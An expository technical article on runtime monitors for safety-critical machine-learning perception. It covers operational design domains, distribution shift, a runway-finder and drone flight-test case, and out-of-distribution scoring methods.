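# Runtime monitors as a way to discover that the operating environment differs from the design

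## How an operating environment can differ from what designers assumed

A runtime monitor is a component that observes a deployed system and signals when a condition, an input or an output departs from what the designers expected. Engineers attach monitors to machine-learning systems in cars, aircraft and robots because a trained model returns an answer for any input, including inputs for which there is no reason to trust it. Monitors are usually used for protection, so after an alarm the system discards the model's answer or hands control to something else. A log of alarms is also evidence about the environment, because an alarm may mark a point where a design assumption is false. A design assumption is a statement about the environment on which the system's design, training data or safety argument relies.

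### A runway finder and its assumptions

An aircraft with a forward camera can work out its position during landing from where the runway appears in the picture. The first step is to find the runway, and a neural network does this by drawing a box around it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built such a runway finder to test monitors on it. They wrote down four conditions for its use:

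- The runway has distinctive markings, such as a centreline and the "piano", the row of stripes at its threshold.
- The aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway.
- The whole runway is visible in the image.
- It is clear daylight, without fog, rain or other bad weather.

To be within the approach cone, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side. Its nose must point between level and 8 degrees down, and its roll and yaw may not exceed 10 degrees.

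The design also depends on two assumptions about the training images that are not among the four conditions: that pictures rendered from Google Earth resemble what a camera sees, and that the 22 runways used for training resemble all the others. The images come from *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), a public dataset of mostly synthetic pictures with some hand-labelled footage of real landings. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of its 12,212 synthetic training images, about 64%, were inside the approach cone. They discarded the rest and trained the network on 6,410 images of the 22 runways, keeping five other runways for validation.

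Some of the dataset's makers have since revised their assumptions. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) note that the first version covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. They also judged some of the original approach positions unrealistic. The new version covers 260 major airports but keeps the fair-weather condition, partly because of a view of where the system should work and partly because some of the image sources cannot render night or bad weather.

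### Written conditions, training data and model scope

The four conditions form an operational design domain (ODD), the written set of conditions for which engineers design a system. The term comes from road vehicles. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, repeats the definition by SAE International, an engineering standards organisation. SAE defines an ODD as the operating conditions for which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, was "specifically designed". An ODD can restrict the environment, location and time of day, and can require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent.

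EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, adapted this definition in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). It separates the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of the machine-learning component inside it. The component's ODD must be more detailed, giving the range and distribution of each parameter and, where appropriate, the dependencies between parameters. Bougacha and colleagues' revised cone has such a dependency, allowing 30 degrees of roll beyond 4,500 metres from the runway but only 10 degrees within 2,500 metres. It is less clear how a developer should arrive at these entries. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a tabular language for them on the grounds that developers have no further guidance.

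Designers choose the operational design domain (ODD), so two teams can define it differently for the same task. For example, an aircraft with its nose three degrees up is outside the cone defined by Dario and colleagues but within the pitch limits of Bougacha and colleagues, who allow up to five degrees.

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples came. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is an input unlike those examples. Model scope is a third idea, which Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define for a model $f$ as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

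$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs and $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer for input $x$. A different model for the same task will usually have a different scope, as will the same model under a different rule for what counts as correct. Dario and colleagues accept a predicted box only if the area it shares with the true box is at least 70% of the area the two cover together. At the more common threshold of 50%, the same network would have a wider scope. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out of model scope" more narrowly, for an image that fails to activate the internal features on which the network's prediction relies. Under that definition, the network can still give a correct answer for an image that is out of scope.

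The ODD's boundary is written down, but the training distribution has no sharp boundary. Guérin and colleagues show this with an image classifier and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The classifier was 93.7% accurate on the original test photographs, and its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as they raised the brightness in three steps. The data don't show which step takes the pictures out of distribution. Model scope has an exact definition, but applying it requires the true answer for every input, which a deployed system doesn't have.

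The ODD, the training distribution and the model scope overlap only in part:

- Outside the ODD: the aircraft approaches in fog. The written conditions exclude this, whether or not the network finds the runway.
- Inside the ODD but unlike the training data: the aircraft approaches a well-marked runway on a clear day, but the runway has sea on both sides and none of the 22 training runways did. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give a road equivalent, a traffic sign so rare that few training images contain it.
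- Familiar but misjudged: Guérin and colleagues' classifier labelled an unaltered photograph of a frog as a ship.
- Unfamiliar but handled correctly: the same classifier recognised a cat at the highest brightness setting, where it was wrong about most pictures.

Training data can also lie outside the ODD, as 36% of the runway images did before Dario and colleagues removed them.

### Three kinds of shift

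A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and the distribution of the data encountered in use. A single odd image may occur by chance, without a shift. If $x$ is an input and $y$ is its correct answer, their joint distribution factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. The examples below come from *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022).

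| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | A delivery drone flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images |
| Label | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | A pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians |
| Concept | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)$, in the strict form | A drone's actuators wear out, so the same command in the same state produces a different motion |

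Papers differ slightly in how they define types of shift. Sinha and colleagues apply "concept shift" to any fundamental change in the process that generates the data. Hodge and colleagues use the term only when $p(x)$ stays fixed, and they also count the arrival of a new class as label shift.

In the pedestrian example, checking single inputs is not enough to detect the change, because each picture of a pedestrian may look just like the training pictures and only the proportion has changed. A shift in the data can also begin in the system's own sensors or software. Hodge and colleagues list a blurred camera and a software module that reports Celsius to a system expecting Fahrenheit as causes of covariate shift, along with heavier fog than the designers planned for.

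### Excluded conditions and unlisted ones

Fog at the runway may be outside the operational design domain (ODD), but encountering it is hardly a discovery, because the designers considered fog and excluded it. EASA calls this kind of data an outlier, meaning that it is outside the range of at least one listed ODD parameter. The more interesting case is what EASA calls a novelty, which is data that satisfies every listed parameter but would have been outside the ODD if the designers had described the ODD correctly, with at least one more parameter.

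Suppose the rain has stopped and a low sun reflects off standing water on the runway. The daylight is clear, the markings are in place, nothing hides the runway and the aircraft is inside the cone. If the glare makes the network fail, the written operational design domain (ODD) is missing an entry, perhaps one for surface water. EASA allows developers to add a novel condition to the ODD after analysis.

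A novelty is a condition that the designers did not anticipate but that satisfies every listed parameter. A check of those parameters will always pass it, so detecting it requires a monitor based on something else, such as the training data or the model's own behaviour. The designers did foresee the excluded conditions, but these can occur more often than assumed. If the safety argument relies on fog being rare, for example, fog on one approach in ten contradicts it.

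### The monitor as guard and as instrument

A monitor can be used as a guard, to determine whether to use the model's answer for the current input, or as an instrument, to update what developers believe about the environment. Driving standards describe what should happen after a guard raises an alarm. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) gives the example of a feature that drives in traffic jams and needs a human to take over when the traffic clears, because free-flowing traffic is outside its operational design domain (ODD). A more automated car must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop, by itself. Hodge and colleagues are closer to the instrument role when they describe monitoring as a way to ensure that design-time assumptions stay valid throughout a system's life. They pair monitoring with an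 update strategy, which is a plan for responding immediately to an alert, assessing its impact and correcting the cause.

Sinha and colleagues distinguish three timescales. The shortest is the single decision, where a missed pedestrian can be disastrous and a safeguard has to act at once. Next is the episode, such as one flight or car journey, within which inputs resemble one another. Developers train a perception model on shuffled images from many trips in all weathers, but one trip will probably have one kind of weather, so errors can cluster. The longest is the data lifecycle, over which developers deploy a system, collect data, retrain and deploy again. A monitor used as a guard works at the first two timescales. One used as an instrument gathers its evidence there too, but developers mostly act on that evidence over the data lifecycle.

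A monitor may need different thresholds as a guard and as an instrument. Suppose it scores 1,000 approaches a day for strangeness, and a strict threshold flags two while a looser one flags fifty. With the looser threshold, a guard would reject the runway finder's answer on fifty approaches a day, although most of those answers would probably be sound. An instrument with the same threshold would give an engineer fifty image sequences to sort. If twelve came from one airport, they might reveal a local condition that the strict threshold would have missed. But if nobody has time to review fifty sequences a day, the instrument may need a stricter threshold than the guard.

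Whether an alarm is false also depends on the monitor's purpose. An alarm on the over-bright cat picture, which the classifier labeled correctly, is false if the monitor is meant to catch model errors, but correct if it is meant to find lighting that the training data lacked. Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions, and that OOD detection is only an ambiguous stand-in for that goal. This is persuasive for a monitor used as a guard against errors, but less so for one used as an instrument to study the environment, because a correct prediction under strange lighting is still evidence that strange lighting occurs.

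A monitor used only as a guard can discard an image once it has decided whether to raise an alarm. If the monitor is also meant to show how the environment differs from the design, the system has to save the image with the time, place, other sensor readings and the monitor's score. It also has to keep a count and a sample of the inputs that raised no alarm, because twelve alarms from one airport mean little unless we know how many aircraft landed there. Storage is limited, and Sinha and colleagues note that a small delivery drone has to select what to keep as it flies. They argue against keeping only a short buffer and uploading it after an incident, because the whole system fails extremely rarely even when its learned components often make errors, so nearly all of those errors would go unrecorded.

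### Differences that leave no trace

A monitor can reveal only differences that change something it measures. In the runway experiment, the ODD monitor checked only one of the written conditions, the approach cone. The dataset included the aircraft's position and attitude and an estimated time of day, but no weather or lighting data. Dario and colleagues then added artificial fog, blur, brightness and noise to the test images. These changes did not affect the position and attitude data, so the ODD monitor could not respond to them, even though the written conditions explicitly exclude fog. A separate monitor that measured image properties, such as brightness, responded to most of the changes.

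Let $z$ stand for everything a monitor measures. If two environments produce the same distribution of $z$, any alarm rule based on $z$ will raise alarms equally often in both, so it can't tell them apart. Under strict concept shift, the right answers change while the input distribution $p(x)$ stays the same, so a monitor that measures only inputs can't detect the change. Adding the model's outputs doesn't help if the model is fixed, since those outputs depend only on the inputs. For a drone with worn actuators, the monitor also needs to measure how the drone moved after a command, which developers can compare with the motion the model predicted.

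## Checking written operating conditions at runtime

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether current conditions satisfy the written ODD. The monitor in the runway experiment had no weather data, so it couldn't check for fog. Much of the work in building an ODD monitor is turning written conditions into numbers that a computer can compare with limits.

### Choosing what to measure

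Two documents from road-vehicle engineering help engineers choose attributes. The first is PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, a checklist that Khastgir (2020) drew up for BSI. It has three headings: scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic and the vehicle's own speed). PAS 1883 informed the second document, the international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), which keeps the three headings. According to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), PAS 1883 is now a guide to applying the ISO standard. A separate BSI taxonomy, *Future flight systems* (2025), covers aircraft.

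The checklists are useful mainly as reminders. For example, glare from a low sun on a wet runway combines two attributes on Khastgir's list, standing water and the position of the sun. A designer working through the list would have had to decide about each attribute, but not necessarily about the combination.

Each attribute then needs a measurable limit. Khastgir reprints the ODD of a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, which allowed wind up to 15 metres per second, rain up to 10 millimetres per hour and standing water in "small depths only". A computer can check the first two with suitable sensors, but it can't check the third until somebody chooses a depth. ISO now requires an objective measurement for every attribute, but its standard doesn't cover monitoring requirements, so developers still have to choose the sensors and margins.

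### A worked example: visibility on approach

Consider the runway finder's ban on fog. Meteorologists measure how clear the air is by the meteorological optical range, the length of air that reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. If this range is $V$, the share of light that survives a distance $d$ is

$$T = 0.05^{\,d/V}$$

The approach cone extends 3 nautical miles, or 5,556 metres, from the runway. Suppose tests in artificial haze show that the network still detects the runway when a tenth of the light gets through. (This figure and the other settings in the example are invented.) Setting $T = 0.1$ gives $V \approx 1.30\,d$, so the optical range must be at least 7.2 kilometres at the far end of the cone. Meteorologists usually define fog as visibility below 1 kilometre. A monitor that used this definition would accept air with an optical range of 2 kilometres, although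 only about 0.02% of the light would cross the full length of the cone.

The one-tenth figure has to come from tests of the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says more generally that a formal specification alone cannot supply the threshold for intervening, and recommends systematic tests around known failures and safety boundaries.

Suppose a sensor beside the runway reports the optical range once a minute and may read up to 10% too high. Adding that margin raises the limit to $1.43\,d$, which is about 8 kilometres at the far end of the cone and 2.7 kilometres at one nautical mile. The limit for one attribute now depends on the value of another, which both EASA and ISO allow. ISO's example is a car with a maximum speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. The 10% margin covers only the sensor's error, so the designer would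 need a further allowance because the fog along the approach may be thicker than the fog beside the runway.

The designer must also decide how long a breach has to last before the monitor raises an alarm. Waiting for two low readings in a row helps rule out a sensor error or a passing wisp of mist, but the second reading may arrive up to two minutes after the fog does. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second covers the 5,556 metres in 79 seconds, so it could land before the alarm. This signal is therefore better suited to a check before the approach begins, with a faster one, perhaps the contrast in the camera image, taking over afterwards. ISO asks for monitoring that forecasts an approaching boundary with enough time to respond.

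The result of a check also depends on the averaging period. If rain falls at 60 millimetres per hour for one minute and then stops for nine, the ten-minute average is 6 millimetres per hour. On Khastgir's scale, the one-minute figure is violent rain and the ten-minute figure is moderate. He therefore requires anyone who sets a rain limit to state the period and area it refers to. For wind, he requires an average, preferably over 2 to 10 minutes, and a separate gust value based on 3 seconds. A limit can also include a duration, as in ISO's example of an ODD that permits up to two minutes of heavy rain.

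The last decision is how to respond when a condition is not met. If visibility is too low before the approach, the crew can fly it without the runway finder. If visibility drops too low during the approach, the system can discard the network's output and use another source of position, or the pilot can abandon the landing. Each response needs a deadline, because a correct warning is of little use if it comes too late to act on.

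A fixed margin doesn't suit every attribute. The cone allows descent paths of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, a band about 156 metres tall at 3 nautical miles from the runway but about 4 metres tall at the near end, 0.08 nautical miles away. An altitude error of 5 metres hardly matters at the far end but is larger than the whole band at the near end. This check also needs a position from a source other than the runway finder, because an error in the runway finder could otherwise hide a breach.

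### The register of assumptions

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a framework for robots and other machines that act physically, sets out what developers should specify for each condition they monitor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists the assumption itself, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response with its deadline, and the authority responsible for confirming or resolving the event. Developers can keep these entries together in a register of assumptions. Part of one for the runway finder might look like this, again with invented settings:

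| Assumption | Signal and update rate | Threshold | Response and deadline | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The air is clear enough to see the runway | Airport visibility sensor, once a minute | Two readings in a row below 8 km | Fly without the runway finder; decide before entering the cone | Flight crew |
| The descent path is between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees | Satellite position and altitude, five times a second | Outside the range for one second | Discard the network's answer within half a second | Flight crew |
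| Poor visibility is rare at the airports served | Count of visibility breaches, once a month | More than 20 per 1,000 approaches | Review the safety argument within 30 days | Safety engineer |
| The 22 training runways resemble the others | None yet | None yet | None yet | Head of data collection |

In the third row, the monitor counts how often visibility is poor, since only a count can show that poor visibility is more common than assumed. The fourth row is mostly empty, but it is useful because it identifies an assumption that no check of the written conditions covers. A detector based on the training data might cover it.

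*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists several ways a monitor can also fail: incomplete coverage, stale information, incorrect thresholds, interrupted service and an overload of alerts. If the visibility sensor loses its connection after reporting 9 kilometres and the monitor keeps comparing that stored value with the limit, the check will pass indefinitely. The register therefore needs a maximum age for each reading. The log should also distinguish "outside the limit" from "no current reading", because an engineer could otherwise mistake a month of network faults for fog.

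### The German flight tests

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested an ODD monitor in flight. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) consider an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing pad. A neural network checks images from a downward-facing camera for people. In October 2022 the team flew a six-rotor drone over an airfield near Cochstedt, using mannequins instead of people.

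The network's domain was narrower than the aircraft's. The drone could fly at up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second, but the network's ODD covered only altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. The team based these limits on the available training data and engineering judgement. Several sub-monitors checked them:

- Altitude: the satellite receiver gave height above a standard model of the Earth's shape, so the software subtracted the terrain height from an elevation map to get height above the ground.
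- Speed: the software compared the flight controller's velocity with the limit.
- Camera angle: the camera was fixed to the drone, which tilts as it accelerates, so the software calculated the angle from the drone's attitude.
- Position: the software checked the drone against four overlapping geofences, which are virtual boundaries on a map, and against a tube around the planned route. A timer also recorded whether it reached each waypoint in time.

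Torens and colleagues used the geofences partly as a substitute for checking that the images had a consistent background, which is harder to measure. They could assume a consistent background over the airfield, without the trees, streets and houses beyond it. If snow covered the airfield, the drone would still be within the geofence, but that assumption would be false.

All twelve flights used the same waypoints. Six had planned settings within the limits, mostly 40 metres and 5 metres per second. The team deliberately planned the other six outside the limits, with one at 80 metres, one at 10 metres, one at 15 metres per second, one both too low and too fast, and two with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. The drone recorded 6,993 images, from which the team picked 587 at random and labelled 684 objects in them by hand.

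Over all the labelled images, 74% of the network's detections were real (its precision), and it found 51% of the objects present (its recall). For images inside the ODD alone, precision rose to 96% and recall to 87%.

This is good evidence that the network works better inside its ODD than far outside it, but weaker evidence for the exact limits. None of the planned altitudes was between 40 and 80 metres, so the flights couldn't show whether 50 metres is the right ceiling. The published scores also combine all the breaches, so they don't show whether altitude, speed or tilt reduced performance the most. Torens and colleagues don't report the share of all cases in which the monitor rejected a correct answer from the network. They had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the tests didn't measure how well an aircraft would respond to an alarm.

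### Learning the boundary from simulation

The DLR team had to judge in advance which attributes mattered, and developers often find this hard. In interviews reported in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), five practitioners said they had difficulty defining metrics for runtime checks. Four said they had no access to the model's internal states, which the study attributes partly to intellectual property protection.

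Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, define the operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions under which using the learned components does not endanger the system's safety. Unlike a written list of conditions, this domain depends on how the system behaves, and its exact boundary may be unknown. They use examples of the system's behaviour to learn a monitor, which predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave the ODD. They tested the approach on a case study from autonomous driving.

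For a car that has to stay in its lane, the method could work as follows:

1. Engineers choose quantities that the car can observe in use, such as rain, speed and the height of the sun.
2. They simulate many drives and label each stretch of observations by whether the car left its lane within the next two seconds.
3. A learning algorithm fits a rule that predicts the label from the observations.
4. The engineers run new simulations and compare the rule's predictions with what happens. This is called conformance testing. Each disagreement is a counterexample, either a missed exit or an unnecessary warning. They add the counterexamples to the training data and repeat the last two steps until the error rate is acceptable.

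The two-second horizon gives the car time to respond. Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, notes that a monitor that reacts only after a violation is often too late. Another advantage is that an engineer can read a decision tree, since it is a series of yes-or-no questions about the observations.

Engineers can also use counterexamples to correct the written ODD before deployment. Suppose the first learned rule warns only when rain exceeds 10 millimetres per hour, but a simulated car leaves its lane in light rain with the sun low ahead. If the written ODD permits this combination, the engineers have found an error in it. If the car has no signal for the sun's position, no rule can distinguish this drive from a safe one with the same readings, so the engineers need another signal.

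### What the statistical guarantee covers

Conformance testing can provide a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose the engineers run $n$ new, independent simulations and the monitor misses an exit in a share $\hat{p}$ of them. If $p$ is the true share over all scenarios that the simulator might generate, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr(p \geq \hat{p} + \varepsilon) \leq e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 10,000 simulations and a 1% chance of the bound being wrong, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.015. If the monitor missed an exit in 0.8% of the simulations, the engineers can be 99% confident that the true share is below about 2.3%. This guarantee is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) because it allows a small error rate and a small chance that the bound fails.

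The simulations must be new each time, because a counterexample that engineers have used to improve the monitor is no longer an independent test of it. An average can also hide a region of inputs where the monitor performs badly. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) suggests calculating a separate bound for each "box" of similar inputs, from the known points inside it. These bounds are more informative, but a box with only 50 points has an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.21 at the same level of confidence, which is too large for most safety purposes.

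A more serious limitation is that the guarantee applies only to scenarios drawn in the same way as the tests. If the simulator renders glare badly, or if glare is much more common on real roads, the true share of missed exits could be far above 2.3%. The guarantee assumes that the simulated and real environments are alike, which is one of the assumptions that a monitor used to discover differences from the design is supposed to test.

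### Conditions that nobody listed

The twelfth DLR flight shows how a check of the written conditions can miss an unlisted one. Torens and colleagues put three layers of transparent tape over the camera lens to imitate a sensor fault that blurs the image. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera vertical, so it stayed within every listed range.

A separate monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (variation in pixel values, which the team used as a stand-in for contrast) and amount of edges. The first three were similar with and without the tape. The edge measure was never above 0.01 with the tape and never below 0.1 on the comparison flights. This gap is wide, but it comes from one artificial fault. The team was also fortunate to have included the edge measure, since the other three would not have distinguished the blurred images from normal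 ones.

ISO accepts that in practice no ODD definition will cover everything a vehicle may meet. Its rules also make the written domain broader than it may appear. Everything inside a listed zone belongs to the ODD unless the developer explicitly excludes it, and listing a broad attribute includes all the standard's subdivisions of it. Allowing "rainfall" without a limit therefore allows a cloudburst. These rules remove ambiguity, but they can also include conditions that nobody considered.

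Checking more attributes helps, but each one needs a signal and adds its own errors. Suppose a monitor checks 30 attributes, and each check has an independent 0.1% chance per approach of falsely reporting a breach. About 3% of approaches would then have at least one false alarm.

### Learning from breaches, near-breaches and other failures

Even an incomplete written domain can be a useful hypothesis about the environment. Suppose engineers record 1,000 attempted approaches and later compare the runway finder's outputs with an accurate satellite track. They keep the network running in the background after a breach, so they know whether its output would have been right.

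Counting breaches shows how often excluded conditions occur. If visibility was below the limit on 60 approaches and the safety argument assumed at most 20, that assumption is doubtful even if the monitor rejected the network's answer every time. The engineers can also check whether the network was wrong on those approaches. If it was right on 55, the limit may be too strict, but they should first check how far below the limit those readings were, and five errors in 60 may still be too many for a landing system.

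Near-breaches are approaches that pass but come close to a limit. If 150 approaches had visibility between 8 and 9 kilometres, a slightly worse season could bring many more breaches. If the network also made more errors in this band than in clearer air, the 8-kilometre limit is probably too low. Engineers can see this only if the log contains the measured values, because a record of passes and failures would show 150 ordinary passes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly argues for watching gradual changes, such as rising uncertainty or more frequent interventions, which can reveal a shrinking safety margin before any event counts as a failure.

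If the system fails while every check passes, the written domain may be incomplete. Suppose the network was wrong on nine approaches where every check passed, and seven of these were at one airport in the early evening. The domain may be missing an attribute, such as the direction of the sun. Other possible explanations are a limit that is too loose, a faulty sensor or a defect in the network unrelated to the environment. The engineers need further tests to choose between these explanations, but the list of attributes gives them a set of conditions to rule out.

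The ODD monitor doesn't identify these nine failures by itself. The engineers found them only because they had a second source of position and had kept data from approaches that raised no alarm. Without such a source, they need other signs of trouble. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording near misses, unexpected stops, repeated retries and human corrections as well as accidents. It also warns that an absence of recorded harm may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance. A pilot who takes over on a clear day, with every check passed, may have noticed a problem the ODD doesn't list.

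## Scoring single inputs for unfamiliarity

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor scores how unfamiliar each input is compared with the training data. Because it doesn't rely on a written list of conditions, it may respond to one that nobody listed, such as glare on a wet runway. Some scores depend only on the image, while others depend as much on the model as on the environment.

### From a score to an alarm

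Most OOD monitors follow the same procedure:

1. Choose a score $s(x)$ that should be higher for less familiar inputs.
2. Fit the score on the training data, for example by recording the average features of each class.
3. Compute the score for some familiar inputs kept out of the fitting, and use the results to set a threshold $t$.
4. In use, raise an alarm whenever $s(x) > t$.

If engineers score 1,000 held-back runway images and set the threshold at the 950th-lowest score, the monitor will flag about 5% of familiar images. The engineers know this figure before deployment, but they don't know what share of unfamiliar images the monitor will miss, because that depends on images they don't have.

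To compare scores, researchers choose a second dataset to stand in for unfamiliar inputs. One common measure is the miss rate at 95% acceptance, the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Another is the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting as half. A score assigned at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5 and an expected miss rate of 95%.

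### Scores computed from the input alone

The simplest scores are image properties such as brightness or the amount of edges. For a property $g$, let $q_{0.005}$ and $q_{0.995}$ be the values below which 0.5% and 99.5% of the training images fall. The monitor raises an alarm if

$$g(x) < q_{0.005} \quad \text{or} \quad g(x) > q_{0.995}$$

An engineer can immediately understand an alarm such as "this image is too dark". In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) judge these checks good at detecting sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but poor at detecting new kinds of object. For example, a truck parked on a runway hardly changes the brightness of the image, so a brightness check could miss it.

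Reconstruction error can pick up more complex differences. An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder $E$, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder $D$, which rebuilds the image from them. If developers train it on familiar images, it should rebuild those well and others badly, so the score is

$$s(x) = \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2$$

Researchers have used an autoencoder's reconstruction error in simulation to anticipate a car's misbehaviour in unexpected weather. This score can fail when an unfamiliar image is simple. For instance, a nearly uniform picture of fog may be easier to reconstruct than a detailed picture of a familiar runway. Ferreira and colleagues add that the autoencoder may generalise differently from the network it is supposed to protect, so a low reconstruction error doesn't mean that the network can handle the image.

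A monitor can estimate the probability density of the training data, $p(x)$, and flag inputs where it is low. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can go wrong even when the estimate is perfect. In its example, each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1.

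The correct density for familiar inputs is the same at −2 and +2, so a monitor based on it scores them as equally strange. But +2 is about seven times as likely to occur among unfamiliar inputs as among familiar ones, while −2 is about 400 times as likely among familiar ones. The monitor's AUROC is 0.86. A monitor based on a badly wrong density model, centred far to the left of all the data, would rank larger numbers as stranger and reach 0.92. The best ranking uses the ratio $p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})/p(x)$, and the training data contain no information about its numerator.

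### Confidence and energy

Other scores come from inside the monitored model. A classifier's last layer produces a number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier's confidence is the highest probability it assigns to any class, and the simplest unfamiliarity score is $1 - \max_i p_i$. The classifier should be less confident about images unlike those it was trained on, so these images should score higher.

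A network is often confident even when an input is unlike anything it was trained on. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It labelled about 4,000 of them as digits with a confidence of at least 0.95. The network's confidence scores for the ten digits must add up to 1, even when the picture shows a shoe.

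Cheng and colleagues used temperature scaling, dividing every logit by 3 before applying softmax, and rejected any image with a confidence below 0.6. This filtered out many of the clothing pictures. The same settings may not suit other unfamiliar images, and Cheng and colleagues criticise their own use of clothing as the only unfamiliar data.

The energy score keeps information that softmax discards:

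$$s(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

Logits of (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) both give a confidence of 0.79, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Their energies are −2.2 and −12.2, so the first input counts as less familiar. Using energy helps if familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits, but an unfamiliar input can also produce large ones. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that is given a picture of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with high confidence.

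Familiar images can also produce low confidence. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes, show more than one kind of object. Low confidence is reasonable for these photographs because more than one label could fit, even though they come from the classifier's training distribution. Li and colleagues found that confidence-based scores distinguished them from unfamiliar photographs with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

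### Distance in feature space

The layer before the logits describes the input by a list of numbers called features. A monitor can measure how far a new input's features $h(x)$ are from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for the spread of the features and the correlations between them. In squared form, the score is

$$s(x) = \min_c \,(h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

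where $\mu_c$ is the average feature list for class $c$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix.

Consider one class and two features, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. For features $(a, b)$ the score becomes

$$s = \frac{a^2 - 1.6ab + b^2}{0.36}$$

Two new images might have features (2, 2) and (2, −2). Each value is two standard deviations from its average, so checking the features separately would pass both images. Both are also the same straight-line distance from the average, about 2.8. But the squared Mahalanobis distance is $1.6/0.36 \approx 4.4$ for (2, 2) and $14.4/0.36 = 40$ for (2, −2). If the features follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 9.2 accepts 99% of familiar images. The monitor would therefore accept (2, 2) and flag (2, −2), where one feature is high and the other is low.

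The score can fail when a class's features don't form a single cluster. Suppose half the training runways have grass around them, with features near (−3, 0), and half have desert, with features near (3, 0). The average is (0, 0), so a new image with exactly those features has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, although no training image is near it. A nearest-neighbour score handles this case better because it measures the distance to the closest training example, which here is about 3. It can also use the $k$-th closest, so that one odd example matters less. However, the monitor has to store and search the training features.

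Neither distance helps if the network has no feature that separates the unfamiliar input from the familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with about 95% accuracy, and then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The network had learned features that distinguish cats from aeroplanes and trucks, and these features are nearly the same for cats and dogs.

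### Boxes around neuron activations

A box monitor records the lowest and highest value of each monitored neuron over the training data. With a small margin $\delta$, the limits for neuron $i$ are

$$m_i = \min_{x \in \text{training data}} h_i(x) - \delta, \qquad M_i = \max_{x \in \text{training data}} h_i(x) + \delta$$

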